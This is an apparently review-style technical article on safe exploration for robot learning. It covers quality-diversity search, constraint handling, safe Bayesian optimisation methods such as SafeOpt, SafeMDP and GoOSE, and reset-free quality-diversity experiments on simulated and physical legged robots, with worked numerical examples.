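People have bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, with no target in mind. Such pictures are notoriously hard to evolve again on purpose. A search that selects for similarity to the target discards the intermediate pictures, because they look nothing like it. Gaier and colleagues tested how well search could match pictures bred this way, and report that quality-diversity search far outperformed search guided by an objective.

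The comparison is somewhat lopsided. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) points out that the rival method pursued a single image-similarity score, and that few studies compare quality-diversity with algorithms that pursue several objectives or solutions at once. *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) made such a comparison by evolving modular robots. The quality-diversity method found the best robot for locomotion and was the only one of three methods that consistently found solutions in every niche, although the multi-objective method did better than the single-objective one.

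Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites*, looked for stepping stones more directly. They represented each search as a network of the solutions it passed through and used betweenness centrality, which measures how often a solution lies on the shortest paths between others. On a robot navigation task, they found clearer evidence of stepping stones in MAP-Elites than in an ordinary genetic algorithm. The evidence was clearest for more direct and local controller encodings. Blocking well-connected intermediate solutions might therefore hurt those searches most, but the study did not test this.

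None of these experiments forbade anything for safety reasons. They support the view that unpromising intermediates matter, but a picture can be unpromising without being dangerous. The effect of a safety constraint on such an archive would depend on where the forbidden cells lie as well as how many there are. In a ten-by-ten grid, forbidding one whole column in the middle removes only ten cells but separates the left side from the right for any search that moves one cell at a time. Ten forbidden cells scattered at random would usually leave many paths between the two sides.

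### Infeasible solutions near the boundary

Research on constrained optimisation offers evidence about the effects of constraints, although mostly in searches for a single best solution. Conventional algorithms rank any feasible solution above any infeasible one, so they approach the boundary of the feasible region only from the inside. *Infeasibility Driven Evolutionary Algorithm (IDEA) for Engineering Design Optimization* (2008) argues that the best solutions to most engineering design problems lie on that boundary. Its algorithm keeps a small proportion of infeasible solutions in the population so that the search can approach the boundary from both sides.

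In *Performance of infeasibility driven evolutionary algorithm (IDEA)*, Singh, Isaacs and colleagues (2009) applied IDEA to problems that change during the search and reported that it converged faster than a conventional evolutionary algorithm. Infeasible solutions can be especially useful for such problems, because a solution just outside the feasible region may become feasible after the next change.

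A later version by Singh, Asafuddoula and Ray (2014), in *Solving problems with a mix of hard and soft constraints*, distinguishes hard constraints, which the designer will not negotiate, from soft ones, which can be traded off. It aims to deliver solutions that strictly satisfy the hard constraints. Singh et al. expect that keeping good infeasible solutions will help where the feasible region is narrow or in separate pieces. The search may therefore still try solutions that violate the hard constraints, even though it aims not to deliver them.

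These results suggest that a strict ban on infeasible solutions slows a search, but they are weaker evidence that the ban cuts off whole regions. The algorithm keeps infeasible solutions close to the boundary, which helps it cross a narrow gap, such as the two cells on the line. This may not help with a wide gap, because the middle is far from the boundary on either side.

Whether a robot could use the same method depends on how harm increases as the robot goes further past a safety limit. If the limit on contact force includes a generous margin, a gait that exceeds it by 2 per cent may only add wear, and an engineer could let the search breed from it. But if the limit is the edge of a table, going even slightly past it can make the robot fall.

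Other algorithms repair each infeasible offspring instead of keeping it. *Feasibility Preserving Constraint-Handling Strategies for Real Parameter Evolutionary Optimization* (Padhye, Mittal and Deb, 2015) studies strategies that bring such solutions back into the permitted space. Suppose repair on the line moved every unsafe offspring to the nearest safe cell before running it. An offspring in cell 4 would go back to cell 3, which achieves nothing, but one in cell 5 would move on to cell 6. Jumps from both cell 2 and cell 3 could then succeed, and the average wait would fall from 400 offspring to 200 with no unsafe evaluations. However, this repair requires knowing that cell 6 is safe before anyone has tried it.

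### When the constraint helps

Some forbidden candidates are dead ends, and a search that keeps them spends evaluations on their offspring. In the line example, once cells 0 to 5 are filled, the last step to cell 6 takes about 12 evaluations. If the archive also held 94 unsafe dead ends, the search would pick each parent only once in 100 draws on average, and the same step would take about 198 evaluations. With roughly 200 filled cells, it would take about 400, as many as a cautious search needs to make the jump.

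Something like this may have happened when Fioravanzo and Iacca used constraint violations as the descriptor of a MAP-Elites grid, since nearly all of its cells were infeasible. The benefit of a restriction is clearer in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, where novelty search nearly always failed once two outer walls were removed. Without those walls, robots could wander off into empty space, and a constraint that prevents this removes nothing the search needs.

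A constraint can speed up a search and block a discovery in the same run, because it removes both dead ends and stepping stones. The net effect depends on how many of each it removes. In an unbounded space, where most novelty is useless, the effort saved could easily outweigh the discoveries lost.

### Going round the gap or jumping over it

The crouching robot got around its gap because it had a second setting to vary. Real controllers often have dozens or hundreds of settings, and each extra one adds directions in which a path might exist. With two settings instead of one, the search may be able to go around a barrier that would otherwise block it completely.

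More dimensions don't guarantee that the search finds the path, though. Covert notes that digital organisms' many possible mutations may create level ridges between fitness peaks, but the peaks are still effectively isolated if evolution can't follow the ridges. When harmful mutations were blocked in the EQU replays, the 20 populations that started from the parent stayed stuck for all 20,000 time units. A longer run might have freed some of them.

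Larger mutations offer a more direct way across. If the probability of a jump on the line rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the filtered search needs only 40 offspring to reach cell 6, while the search with unsafe parents needs about 19. The filter's disadvantage shrinks from a factor of 14 to a factor of two. Covert's experiments deliberately excluded such jumps by allowing each newborn only one mutation. They may therefore overstate how much a ban would hinder a search that sometimes changes several things at once.

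The maps that Liapis and colleagues evolved by mutation alone suggest the same conclusion. Once the search had a feasible map to start from, refusing to breed from infeasible maps reduced diversity very little.

Large jumps are the hardest moves for a safety model to verify. The line example assumed a perfect filter, which could tell that cell 6 was safe. A real filter has to infer this from trials in cells 0 to 3. Its estimate is very uncertain at that distance, so cell 6 may look no safer than cells 4 and 5. The search would then reject the one offspring that had crossed the gap. For this reason, guarantees about safe exploration usually cover only the best solution reachable through the known-safe region, not safe solutions beyond a gap.

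### Crossing in simulation

A search in an isolated simulator can breed from robots that fall, so it can cross the gap at full speed and return only the safe solution on the other side. The 5.7 unsafe evaluations on the line would take a little computing time.

If the simulator misjudges how hard the robot falls in cells 4 and 5, that doesn't affect any real robot, because none goes there. But it has to be accurate about cell 6, which has no real evidence nearby. Most of the grasps that Huber and colleagues transferred from simulation failed on real arms. Someone still has to run the first real trial on the far side of the gap, with whatever protection is available, such as a harness or a low power limit.

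### Low fitness and danger

The biological evidence applies only partly to safety constraints, because Covert's experiments blocked any mutation that slowed a program's copying, even by a few per cent. Such a mutation puts the program at a disadvantage but harms nobody. A safety constraint, by contrast, would let a robot become slower, clumsier or further from its goal, as long as it stayed within its force limit.

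Most stepping stones in the novelty search literature are of this permitted kind. A maze robot that heads away from the goal scores badly on fitness but is in no danger. Pushing the fingers together in a Chinese finger trap is a step backwards, but it doesn't hurt. A search that rewards novelty and constrains only harm keeps all of these intermediates, whereas the digital organisms lost all of theirs. A safety constraint should therefore usually hinder a search less than the restriction Covert tested.

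Safety constraints are more likely to cut off useful stepping stones where poor performance and danger coincide. When a two-legged robot is learning to walk, the same falls that lower its score can break it. Fast running may similarly lie beyond a range of speeds at which every early controller is unstable. Designers can check for this by running the search in simulation twice, once with unsafe candidates as parents and once without, and comparing the safe solutions each run finds. If the second run finds the same solutions given more time, the constraint only delays the search. If it never finds some of them, there may be a gap between safe regions that the search can't cross, and designers can look for a second safe seed or another setting to vary before putting any hardware at risk.

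## How can a known-safe region be enlarged without leaving it?

Before a search runs on hardware, it needs a rule for deciding which untested candidates are safe enough to try. In safe Bayesian optimisation, the search tries a candidate inside the known-safe region, often near its edge, adds the result to a statistical model, and recalculates the region. Each trial stays within the region known to be safe at the time, but the region can grow a long way over many trials.

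### A second measurement

The robot controller with one setting, x, shows how the region grows. The engineer had tested x = 0 and measured a safety margin of 1.0, and with β = 1 the Gaussian process certified settings up to about 0.83. Suppose x can't be negative. The engineer now tests x = 0.8, just inside the limit, and measures a margin of 0.9. The prediction then becomes:

predicted margin = 0.733 · exp(−x²/2) + 0.368 · exp(−(x − 0.8)²/2)

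The two weights are the ones that make the formula give 1.0 at x = 0 and 0.9 at x = 0.8. Write k₁ and k₂ for the two exponentials, which are the correlations between setting x and the two tested settings. The new error bar is:

error bar = √(1 − (k₁² + k₂² − 1.452 · k₁ · k₂) / 0.473)

Here 1.452 is twice the correlation between the tested settings, 0.726, and 0.473 is 1 − 0.726².

| Setting | Lower bound before the second test | Predicted margin after it | Error bar after it | Lower bound after it |
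|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.19 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | −0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 2.0 | −0.86 | 0.28 | 0.81 | −0.54 |

The lower bound now reaches zero at about x = 1.51, so one safe test has moved the edge there from 0.83. How far the edge moves also depends on the measured margin. If the test had given a margin of 0.3, which is still safe, the edge would have moved only to about 1.0, because the margin would appear to be falling quickly.

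If the engineer next tests x = 1.5 and measures 0.7, the edge moves to about 2.2. The region then includes the setting at distance 2, which novelty search would have chosen right after the first test. The cautious search can test that setting too, but only after two intermediate tests with good results.

Certification is weak with β = 1, because the estimated chance of harm at 0.8 before the test there was 15 per cent, which few engineers would accept. With β = 2, the safe region grows in smaller steps, but repeated tests can still extend it a long way. The first edge is at 0.47, and a test at 0.45 that measured 0.95 would move it to about 1.0.

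### How SafeOpt chooses what to try

Sui and colleagues turned this procedure into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It starts from a safe seed and repeats these steps:

1. Use all measurements so far to compute an upper and a lower confidence bound for each candidate.
2. Certify the candidates that the lower bounds show to be safe.
3. Find the expanders, the certified candidates whose measurement might allow SafeOpt to certify new ones.
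4. Find the maximisers, the certified candidates that might still turn out to be the best.
5. Among the expanders and maximisers, measure the candidate with the widest gap between its bounds.

To certify candidates, SafeOpt uses a Lipschitz constant L, which caps how much the measured quantity can change per unit of distance. It certifies a candidate x′ if some already certified x satisfies:

lower bound at x − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ threshold

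Suppose the threshold is 10, L is 2, and a certified candidate has a lower bound of 14 and an upper bound of 18. Its lower bound certifies everything within a distance of 2, since 14 − 2 × 2 = 10. If a measurement raised its lower bound to 18, it would certify everything within a distance of 4. The candidate is therefore an expander if any uncertified candidate lies within that distance. It is also a maximiser if no certified candidate has a lower bound above 18.

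L is often hard to estimate. Sui and colleagues note that in practice the algorithm can run without L and certify a candidate as safe from the candidate's own lower bound, as in the one-setting example.

A wide error bar therefore counts against an untested candidate at step 2, but in its favour at step 5 once SafeOpt has certified it. In the one-setting example, after the first test, the widest error bar in the certified region is at its edge. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which applied a modified SafeOpt to small flying robots, also found that the most uncertain safe settings usually lie on the boundary.

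Recent control methods also separate exploration from safety. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) plans paths that maximise the sum of the model's error bars, subject to separate safety constraints. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), the objective rewards high variance, and a safety layer filters the resulting choices.

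Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, which picks the certified candidate with the highest upper bound, and with GP-UCB, which picks the highest upper bound among all candidates, with no safety rule. On 100 random functions, SafeOpt found better solutions than Safe-UCB on average. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because it didn't measure boundary candidates with low values, even when measuring them could have enlarged the safe region.

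Sui and colleagues also tested the algorithms on recorded data, including film ratings. For one user, all three algorithms started from *Return of the Jedi*. SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold, which was the average rating, but GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below it. GP-UCB's recommendations were more varied, which they attribute to its lack of a safety restriction. On recorded responses to spinal stimulation in rats, SafeOpt explored much of the reachable set and very rarely chose a setting whose response fell below the threshold.

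### What the guarantee covers

Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt is safe and effective under these assumptions:

- The seed contains at least one candidate, and everything in it is safe.
- The measured quantity changes no faster than L allows, and its smoothness fits the Gaussian process's kernel, with a known limit B on how irregular it can be.
- Measurement noise averages zero and stays within a known limit.
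- The confidence bounds are wide enough, according to a formula that depends on B and on an allowed failure probability δ.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that SafeOpt measures is safe, and after a finite number of measurements its recommendation is within a chosen accuracy ε of the best reachable candidate. A candidate is reachable if SafeOpt could certify it in steps from the seed, knowing the value of each certified candidate only to within ε.

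The best reachable candidate may not be the best safe one. Take five settings in a row, one unit apart, with L = 1 and a threshold of 0:

| Setting | 0 (seed) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True margin | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

All five settings are safe. With perfect measurements, the margin of 1.3 at setting 0 is enough to certify setting 1, which certifies setting 2, which certifies setting 3. But the margin of 0.4 at setting 3 is too small to certify setting 4, so SafeOpt never tries it, even though it is the best of the five. If the margins are measured only to within 0.15, SafeOpt stops at setting 2, where the guaranteed margin of 0.95 is too small to certify setting 3. A search can therefore miss a good solution even when no unsafe settings separate it from the starting point.

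A larger seed can help. In one experiment in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020), the true optimum lay outside the regions that SafeOpt-type methods could reach. A method that first sampled at random from the seed outperformed those methods once the seed contained enough safe actions. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), on mobile networks, warns that a poor seed combined with conservative settings can confine the search to its initial region. The algorithm in *GoSafe* (2021) can reach separate safe regions by monitoring each uncertain trial and switching to a safe backup policy if necessary.

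The width of the confidence bounds also matters for how useful the guarantee is. In the original theory, the multiplier on the error bar is:

multiplier = √(2B + 300 · γ · log³(t/δ))

Here t is the trial number, and γ measures how much t measurements can reveal about the unknown function. With B = 1, γ = 1, t = 1 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the multiplier is about 90. In the one-setting example, the first test would then certify settings only up to about 0.01 instead of 0.83, so the search would hardly move.

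Engineers therefore use much smaller multipliers. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that most applications fix β at a value such as 2 or 3, which often invalidates the guarantee but can still make the search usefully cautious. If the model is correct and β is 2, a candidate exactly on the edge has a 2.3 per cent chance of being unsafe. Thirty independent trials of this kind would have about a 50 per cent chance of including at least one unsafe candidate. This risk matters for methods that deliberately sample near the edge.

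### Being able to return

SafeOpt assumes the search can try any certified candidate at any time. A robot exploring terrain can't do this, because it has to travel through other places to reach each one. A flat patch at the bottom of a crater may be safe to stand on, but the robot might not be able to climb out.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to such problems. A Markov decision process describes a world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the region it may visit only if all of these conditions hold:

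- The confidence bounds show that the state is safe.
- The agent can reach it from the current region.
- From there, the agent can return to the current region through states that the bounds show to be safe.

The algorithm then picks the most uncertain expander and travels there by the shortest safe path. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, under assumptions similar to SafeOpt's, it will with high probability explore the whole safely reachable region to a chosen accuracy without visiting an unsafe state.

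Researchers tested SafeMDP with a simulated rover on a map of real Martian terrain measuring 120 by 70 metres. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the safety limit at 25. Each strategy ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action.

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Safely explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area |
| Most uncertain safe move, ignoring expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
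| Safe moves, ignoring the need to return | Quickly got stuck with no safe path onward |
| Most uncertain move, with no safety limit | Crossed the edge of a crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

Seeking uncertainty inside the safe region was therefore safe but inefficient. SafeMDP did much better because it focused on measurements that could enlarge the region. But the evidence comes from one map, and Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the model to that map's resolution. They also used a fixed, less conservative β, intended to provide safety at each step but not over the whole run.

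An agent can also weigh the risk of being unable to return against what it might learn. In an example in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), moving east brings much higher exploration bonuses, but unknown terrain has a one in five chance of blocking the way back. The agent moves east under a looser safety setting but not under the strictest one.

SafeMDP assumes that each action has a known, certain effect on the agent's position. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends goal-driven safe exploration to worlds where actions have random effects. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from a pessimistic policy known to be safe instead of from a set of safe states.

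### Enlarging the region only where needed

SafeOpt and SafeMDP take many measurements at parts of the boundary that are irrelevant to the final goal. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* introduces StageOpt, an algorithm that first enlarges the safe region for a fixed number of steps and then optimises inside it with a standard method. StageOpt still explores boundaries that may not matter.

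Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), let the goal decide where to enlarge the region. Their method, GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), works as an add-on to an algorithm that has no safety rule:

1. The algorithm proposes a candidate from among those that could be safe on an optimistic estimate.
2. If GoOSE has already certified the candidate, the algorithm runs it.
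3. If not, GoOSE measures certified candidates that could help to certify the proposed one.
4. Once GoOSE certifies the proposal, the algorithm runs it. If GoOSE finds that it can't certify the proposal to the required accuracy, it removes that candidate and asks for another.

The researchers tested GoOSE on finding a safe path to a given destination. In 800 simulated grid worlds, it needed about 40 per cent as many samples as SafeMDP to find a first path. In 64 scenarios on real Mars terrain, it needed 30 per cent as many samples as SafeMDP and 38 per cent as much computing time per iteration. Its exploration cost, which reflects how far the rover has to travel, was 13 per cent of SafeMDP's.

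SafeMDP was a weak baseline here because it can't take a destination into account. Another algorithm, SEO, can, and it needed 38 per cent as many samples as SafeMDP in the Mars experiments. Its travel costs were under 1 per cent of SafeMDP's and far lower than GoOSE's, but it took about five times as much computing time as SafeMDP and isn't guaranteed to find a path when one exists.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) applies the same principle to controlling a system whose dynamics are partly unknown. Its algorithm reduces uncertainty only in regions that matter for good performance. It uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of safety, and it replans after each measurement instead of first returning to the safe set.

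### Choosing by novelty inside the certified set

A designer could keep SafeOpt's certified set but choose candidates from it by novelty. The safety part of the guarantee should still hold, because it depends on confidence bounds that hold for every candidate at once, which makes every way of choosing within the certified set equally safe. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves the safety of its own algorithm on this basis.

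The guarantee of eventually exploring the whole reachable region would not carry over to novelty search. Suppose one certified candidate has a novelty score of 4 and a safety error bar of 0.1, and another, near the edge of the safe region, has a novelty score of 1 and an error bar of 0.8. Novelty search picks the first, although measuring it would reveal little about what lies beyond the edge. Measuring the second might enlarge the region.

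When measurements are noisy, SafeOpt sometimes has to measure the same candidate repeatedly before its lower bound is high enough to certify the neighbours, but novelty search gives little reward for repeating a trial whose behaviour is already in the archive.

Novelty search may eventually reach the edge of the certified region, because once the archive covers the interior, the remaining novel behaviours may lie near the boundary. But it won't favour candidates there if the behaviour descriptor ignores what makes them different. To make sure they are tried, a designer could reserve some trials for expanders, the safe candidates whose evaluation could enlarge the region.

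The search would also need to estimate novelty before running a candidate. *BEACON* (Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson, 2024) does this for costly experiments in chemistry and materials science. It fits Gaussian processes that predict a candidate's behaviour from its settings. For each choice, it draws one plausible function from the model and gives each candidate the usual novelty score, based on the behaviour that function predicts. The past behaviours used for comparison are the model's smoothed estimates, so a noisy measurement is less likely to make an old behaviour look new. In tests that included porous materials and molecules, BEACON found a wider range of behaviours than several competing methods with the same number of evaluations. A designer could restrict its choices to candidates that a separate safety model has certified.

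Another way to combine novelty with caution is to have novelty search make proposals and GoOSE try to certify each one. In the one-setting example, novelty search proposes x = 2, and GoOSE could approve it after tests such as those at 0.8 and 1.5. This would direct the expansion towards novel behaviour, but each distant proposal could require many preliminary tests, and GoOSE would reject any it couldn't certify.

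Published experiments with a novelty score inside a SafeOpt-style certified set are hard to find. The closest work is probably by As and colleagues, who built an agent that seeks uncertainty among certified policies. They prove that it stays safe in every episode with high probability, and that after enough exploration it finds a nearly optimal policy within the safe set it can reach. *Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control* (2022) has groups of agents spread out to cover an area while learning which locations are safe. This resembles filling an archive, but with places instead of kinds of behaviour. *Guided Safe Shooting* (2022) uses MAP-Elites to generate varied action sequences for a planner and discards those that its model predicts are unsafe.

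Even a successful combination would not be open-ended as Hughes and colleagues define the term. SafeOpt and GoOSE search a fixed set of candidates, and the certified region stops growing when no more of them are reachable. A search that keeps inventing new kinds of candidate would need a safety model that also applies to them. However, SafeOpt certifies each candidate before running it, rather than approving the search as a whole. As long as the model's assumptions remain valid, this avoids the failure that Sheth and colleagues describe, relying on an old approval for new products.

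### Wrong model settings

The engineer also has to choose the length scale, which sets how quickly correlations fade with distance. In the one-setting example, it was 1. If the right value is 0.5, the actual chance of harm in the test at x = 0.8 is 39 per cent rather than 15, and the search would have left the safe region without its calculations showing this.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* cites an application in which wrong model settings led to safety violations. Many researchers therefore fix the settings in advance instead of estimating them during the search, but the review notes that it isn't always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function. It also describes LoSBO, an alternative algorithm that relies only on limits on the noise and on how fast the function can change. An engineer may be able to estimate the limit on the rate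 of change from a simulation, but that estimate can also be wrong.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) adjusts the width of the confidence bounds according to how often violations occur. Its algorithm keeps a running total, which changes after each trial by:

η · (1 if the trial was unsafe, otherwise 0, minus the target rate)

With η = 0.1 and a target rate of 5 per cent, an unsafe trial raises the total by 0.095 and a safe one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe trials offset one unsafe trial. This adjustment can correct a badly chosen width, but only by learning from violations. It suits problems where an occasional violation is tolerable, such as a brief drop in service quality, but not problems where the first violation would destroy a robot.

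### Many settings at once

The original SafeOpt compares every candidate on a grid. Sui and colleagues used 50 values for each of two settings in their synthetic tests, which makes 2,500 candidates. With six settings, the same spacing would give more than 15 billion.

Some later methods avoid the grid. *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022) reformulates SafeOpt's sample selection as a series of optimisation problems. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* chooses the safe candidate expected to be most informative, using a criterion derived directly from the Gaussian process. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) describes a swarm-based version of SafeOpt that searches for expanders and maximisers with moving groups of points.

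These methods save computing time, but they still need data to certify a region as safe. If five tests are enough to certify the useful range of one setting, covering every combination at the same spacing takes 25 tests for two settings and nearly 10 million for ten. The search can use far fewer tests if only a few settings affect safety, or if, like GoOSE, it certifies only the candidates it needs. This approach may still be impractical for a robot controller with dozens of settings unless the designer first narrows them to a few important ones.

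### Hazards that give no gradual warning

All these methods infer the safety of an untested candidate from similar ones already tested, so they need measured safety to fall gradually as the search approaches danger. Turchetta and colleagues (2016) point out that safe exploration without prior knowledge is impossible if safety can change discontinuously.

Suppose a joint of the robot hits a mechanical stop and breaks at x = 1.1. After safe tests at 0 and 0.8, the model predicts a margin of 0.70 at x = 1.2, with an error bar of 0.28. It puts the chance of harm below 1 per cent and certifies the setting even with β = 2, so the search runs the trial and the robot breaks.

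Some experiments report only whether a trial succeeded or crashed. The 2026 review describes several ways to handle this, such as giving crashed trials a fixed penalty or training a classifier to predict crashes. These methods steer the search away from conditions similar to those of earlier crashes, so they don't prevent the first one. The review also describes methods that allow a limited number of failures, which is realistic for a cheap robot with spare parts.

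Designers can sometimes choose a safety measurement that gives warning before a failure. For a robot on a table, a sensor that only detects falls responds too late, but one that measures the distance to the edge shows when the robot is getting close. Designers need to know about the edge beforehand to choose that measurement. A search that produces new kinds of behaviour may also produce new kinds of hazard, for which nobody has chosen a measurement.

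## Can robots search for new behaviours without dangerous trials?

Certifying candidates one by one is slow for a robot with dozens of settings, and a quality-diversity search needs many trials. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, testing each gait in the six-legged robot's map took five seconds of walking. At that rate, 20 million evaluations would take more than three years on a real robot. *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* (Allard, Smith and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure of 40 million evaluations, which would take 6.3 years. Each trial must also start from the same place, so someone would have to carry the robot back every time.

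*Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (Lim, Reichenbach and Cully, 2022) describes a search that needs far fewer real trials and doesn't require anyone to carry the robot back to its starting point. The search tests candidate behaviours in a model that the robot learns from its own experience, and it chooses each real trial to suit the robot's current position.

### Rehearsal in a learned model

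The rehearsal comes from an earlier method, dynamics-aware QD. Several neural networks learn to predict the robot's next state from its current state and motor command. The algorithm feeds each prediction back in as the current state to produce a whole imagined trial, with a predicted performance score and behaviour descriptor. It can then select and mutate candidates for many generations without moving the robot. An imagined archive stores the results, and the robot performs only candidates that look new or better than existing ones. According to Lim and colleagues, this made the search about 20 times more sample-efficient.

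Disagreement among the networks' predictions measures epistemic uncertainty, as in the curiosity method of Pathak and colleagues. Here it is averaged over all the steps of an imagined trial. The search can favour candidates with high disagreement to learn more, or avoid them when the robot is close to danger.

### Filtering, ranking and recovery

Reset-free QD repeats these steps:

1. Search in the model, and put candidates that are not yet in the real archive into a buffer.
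2. Predict where each candidate would take the robot from its present position, and set aside those that fail a safety filter.
3. Rank the others, for example by novelty or disagreement, and run the top one.
4. Offer the result to the real archive and retrain the model.

If the robot leaves the safe area, the search for new behaviours stops and a recovery policy takes over. This policy looks through the behaviours the robot has already performed and picks the one that should improve safety most.

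The designer supplies a map of the dangerous area, and the algorithm measures safety at a position s as:

ε(s) = (distance from s to danger − β) / (largest such distance so far − β)

Here β is an optional buffer. In a circular safe area with a radius of 2 metres and no buffer, ε is 1 at the centre, 0.25 at half a metre from the edge, and 0 at the edge.

The simplest filter requires a predicted ε above zero after the trial. A stricter one depends on the robot's current position:

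ε after the trial > ε now · (1 − ε now)

The robot may give up at most a fraction ε of its present margin. When it is 1 metre from the edge of the circle, ε is 0.5, so it may go to within half a metre of the edge. When it is 20 centimetres from the edge, ε is 0.1, so it must stay at least 18 centimetres away.

Two further filters restrict the direction of movement. One accepts only movements within 90 degrees of the direction in which safety improves fastest, which in a circle is towards the centre. The other requires the cosine of the angle between the movement and that direction to be at least ε · (1 − ε). As published, this formula is strictest halfway to the centre, where it allows about 76 degrees, and it allows the full 90 at the edge, although Lim and colleagues describe the filter as strictest near the edge.

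All four filters check only where a trial is predicted to end, so they could pass a behaviour that crosses a dangerous spot on the way. They also ignore the uncertainty in the model's prediction, which a certified safe set accounts for. If the search then ranks candidates by high disagreement, it favours those whose predicted end points are least reliable.

### A six-legged robot in simulation

Lim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot with 18 joints that had to learn to walk in every direction. They ran each method 10 times, with 10,000 evaluations per run, in a circular safe area with a radius of 2 metres. The two comparison methods had no way to return the robot to the safe area, so the researchers put it back at the start whenever it strayed more than 50 centimetres outside.

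| Method | Manual resets per run | Steps outside the safe area per run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain QD | 54 | 908 |
| Dynamics-aware QD | 114 | 1,039.5 |
| Reset-free QD | 0 | 1.0 |

The comparison methods spent roughly a tenth of each run outside the safe region. Reset-free QD almost never left it, and the spread between runs (a standard deviation of 2.8 steps) implies that a single run accounted for most of its violations. Reset-free QD also reached slightly higher coverage and QD-score than dynamics-aware QD, so staying safe did not worsen the search here.

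The filter loses few stepping stones because it mostly delays candidates. The safety limit applies to the robot's position, while the archive records how far and in which direction each behaviour moves the robot. A walk that would take the robot out of the safe area from one spot is safe from another, so a candidate that fails the filter can wait in the buffer until the robot has moved. Waiting would not help with a gait that topples the robot wherever it stands.

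The simplest filter and the position-based one led to clearly more recoveries than the directional ones. The position-based filter may have done poorly because it lets a robot near the centre walk almost to the edge, from an ε of 0.9 to just over 0.09, and stay there, where a small prediction error takes it outside. The best combinations used the last directional filter and ranked candidates by novelty or high disagreement.

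A directional filter needs a single safest direction, which a cluttered room doesn't have. For closed rooms of 4 by 4 metres with up to 15 columns, the researchers used the simplest filter and ranked candidates by predicted safety and low disagreement. Their archives were about as good as those of dynamics-aware QD with a manual reset after every collision. Without resets, dynamics-aware QD's archives quickly got worse as the number of columns grew. The researchers expected that ranking by novelty might have slightly improved their own archives but reduced safety.

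### Why varied candidates were safer

Lim and colleagues also changed how the imagined search produced its candidates. One version aimed for high disagreement, one for low disagreement, and one for progress in a random direction, as a stand-in for novelty. A fourth used ordinary variation with no particular aim. The ordinary candidates gave the highest coverage and the fewest recoveries under every ranking measure, including high disagreement.

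Lim and colleagues suggest that the specialised candidates were too similar to one another. If a robot near the eastern edge needs to walk west, 50 candidates that all go roughly east are unsuitable, even if they would be informative elsewhere. A varied buffer probably contains a new behaviour that heads west. In this experiment, diversity improved both safety and the archive.

The explanation is still a hypothesis, and it applies only to some kinds of danger. Variety helps when one behaviour can undo the effect of another, as walking west undoes walking east, but it wouldn't help a robot that has broken a leg.

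### Two hours on a physical robot

Smith, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, ran the method on a small 3D-printed robot with four legs and 12 joints. To their knowledge, this was the first QD search on a physical robot without a simulator. Cameras tracked the robot's position. It could explore within 50 centimetres of its starting point and had to head back if it went further. The run ended after two hours, or sooner if the robot went beyond 75 centimetres.

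Each controller had 24 parameters and ran for five seconds. The first 10 controllers were random. Smith and colleagues compared the full method with versions that lacked the predictive model, the recovery policy or both, and ran each version four times.

| Predictive model and filter | Recovery policy | Average evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 600 |
| No | Yes | 1,400 |
| Yes | No | About 100 |
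| No (MAP-Elites) | No | About 100 |

Without recovery, the robot soon left the permitted zone and its archive stayed small. The filter delayed its exit only slightly. With recovery, both versions learned enough in two hours to navigate a maze, and they matched each other in coverage and best performance. The version without a model did slightly better in the maze, although its archive had more behaviours that barely moved the robot.

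The model therefore reduced the number of trials by more than half but saved no time. At five seconds each, 1,400 trials take nearly two hours, while 600 take 50 minutes. Training the model and making predictions took much of the remaining time. Smith and colleagues note that the robot could keep walking while the model trains, and that fewer trials mean less risk of damage.

In simulation, the filter was mainly responsible for keeping the robot safe, since reset-free QD needed only 3.5 recovery steps per run on average. On the physical robot, safety depended mainly on recovery. The robot's model had data from a few hundred trials at most, its sensors and motors were noisier, and its zone was much smaller, so the same prediction error could carry it outside. Smith and colleagues don't report how often each version strayed into the recovery zone. Those counts would show whether the filter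 prevented any violations when recovery was also available. With only four runs per version, small differences between the archives mean little.

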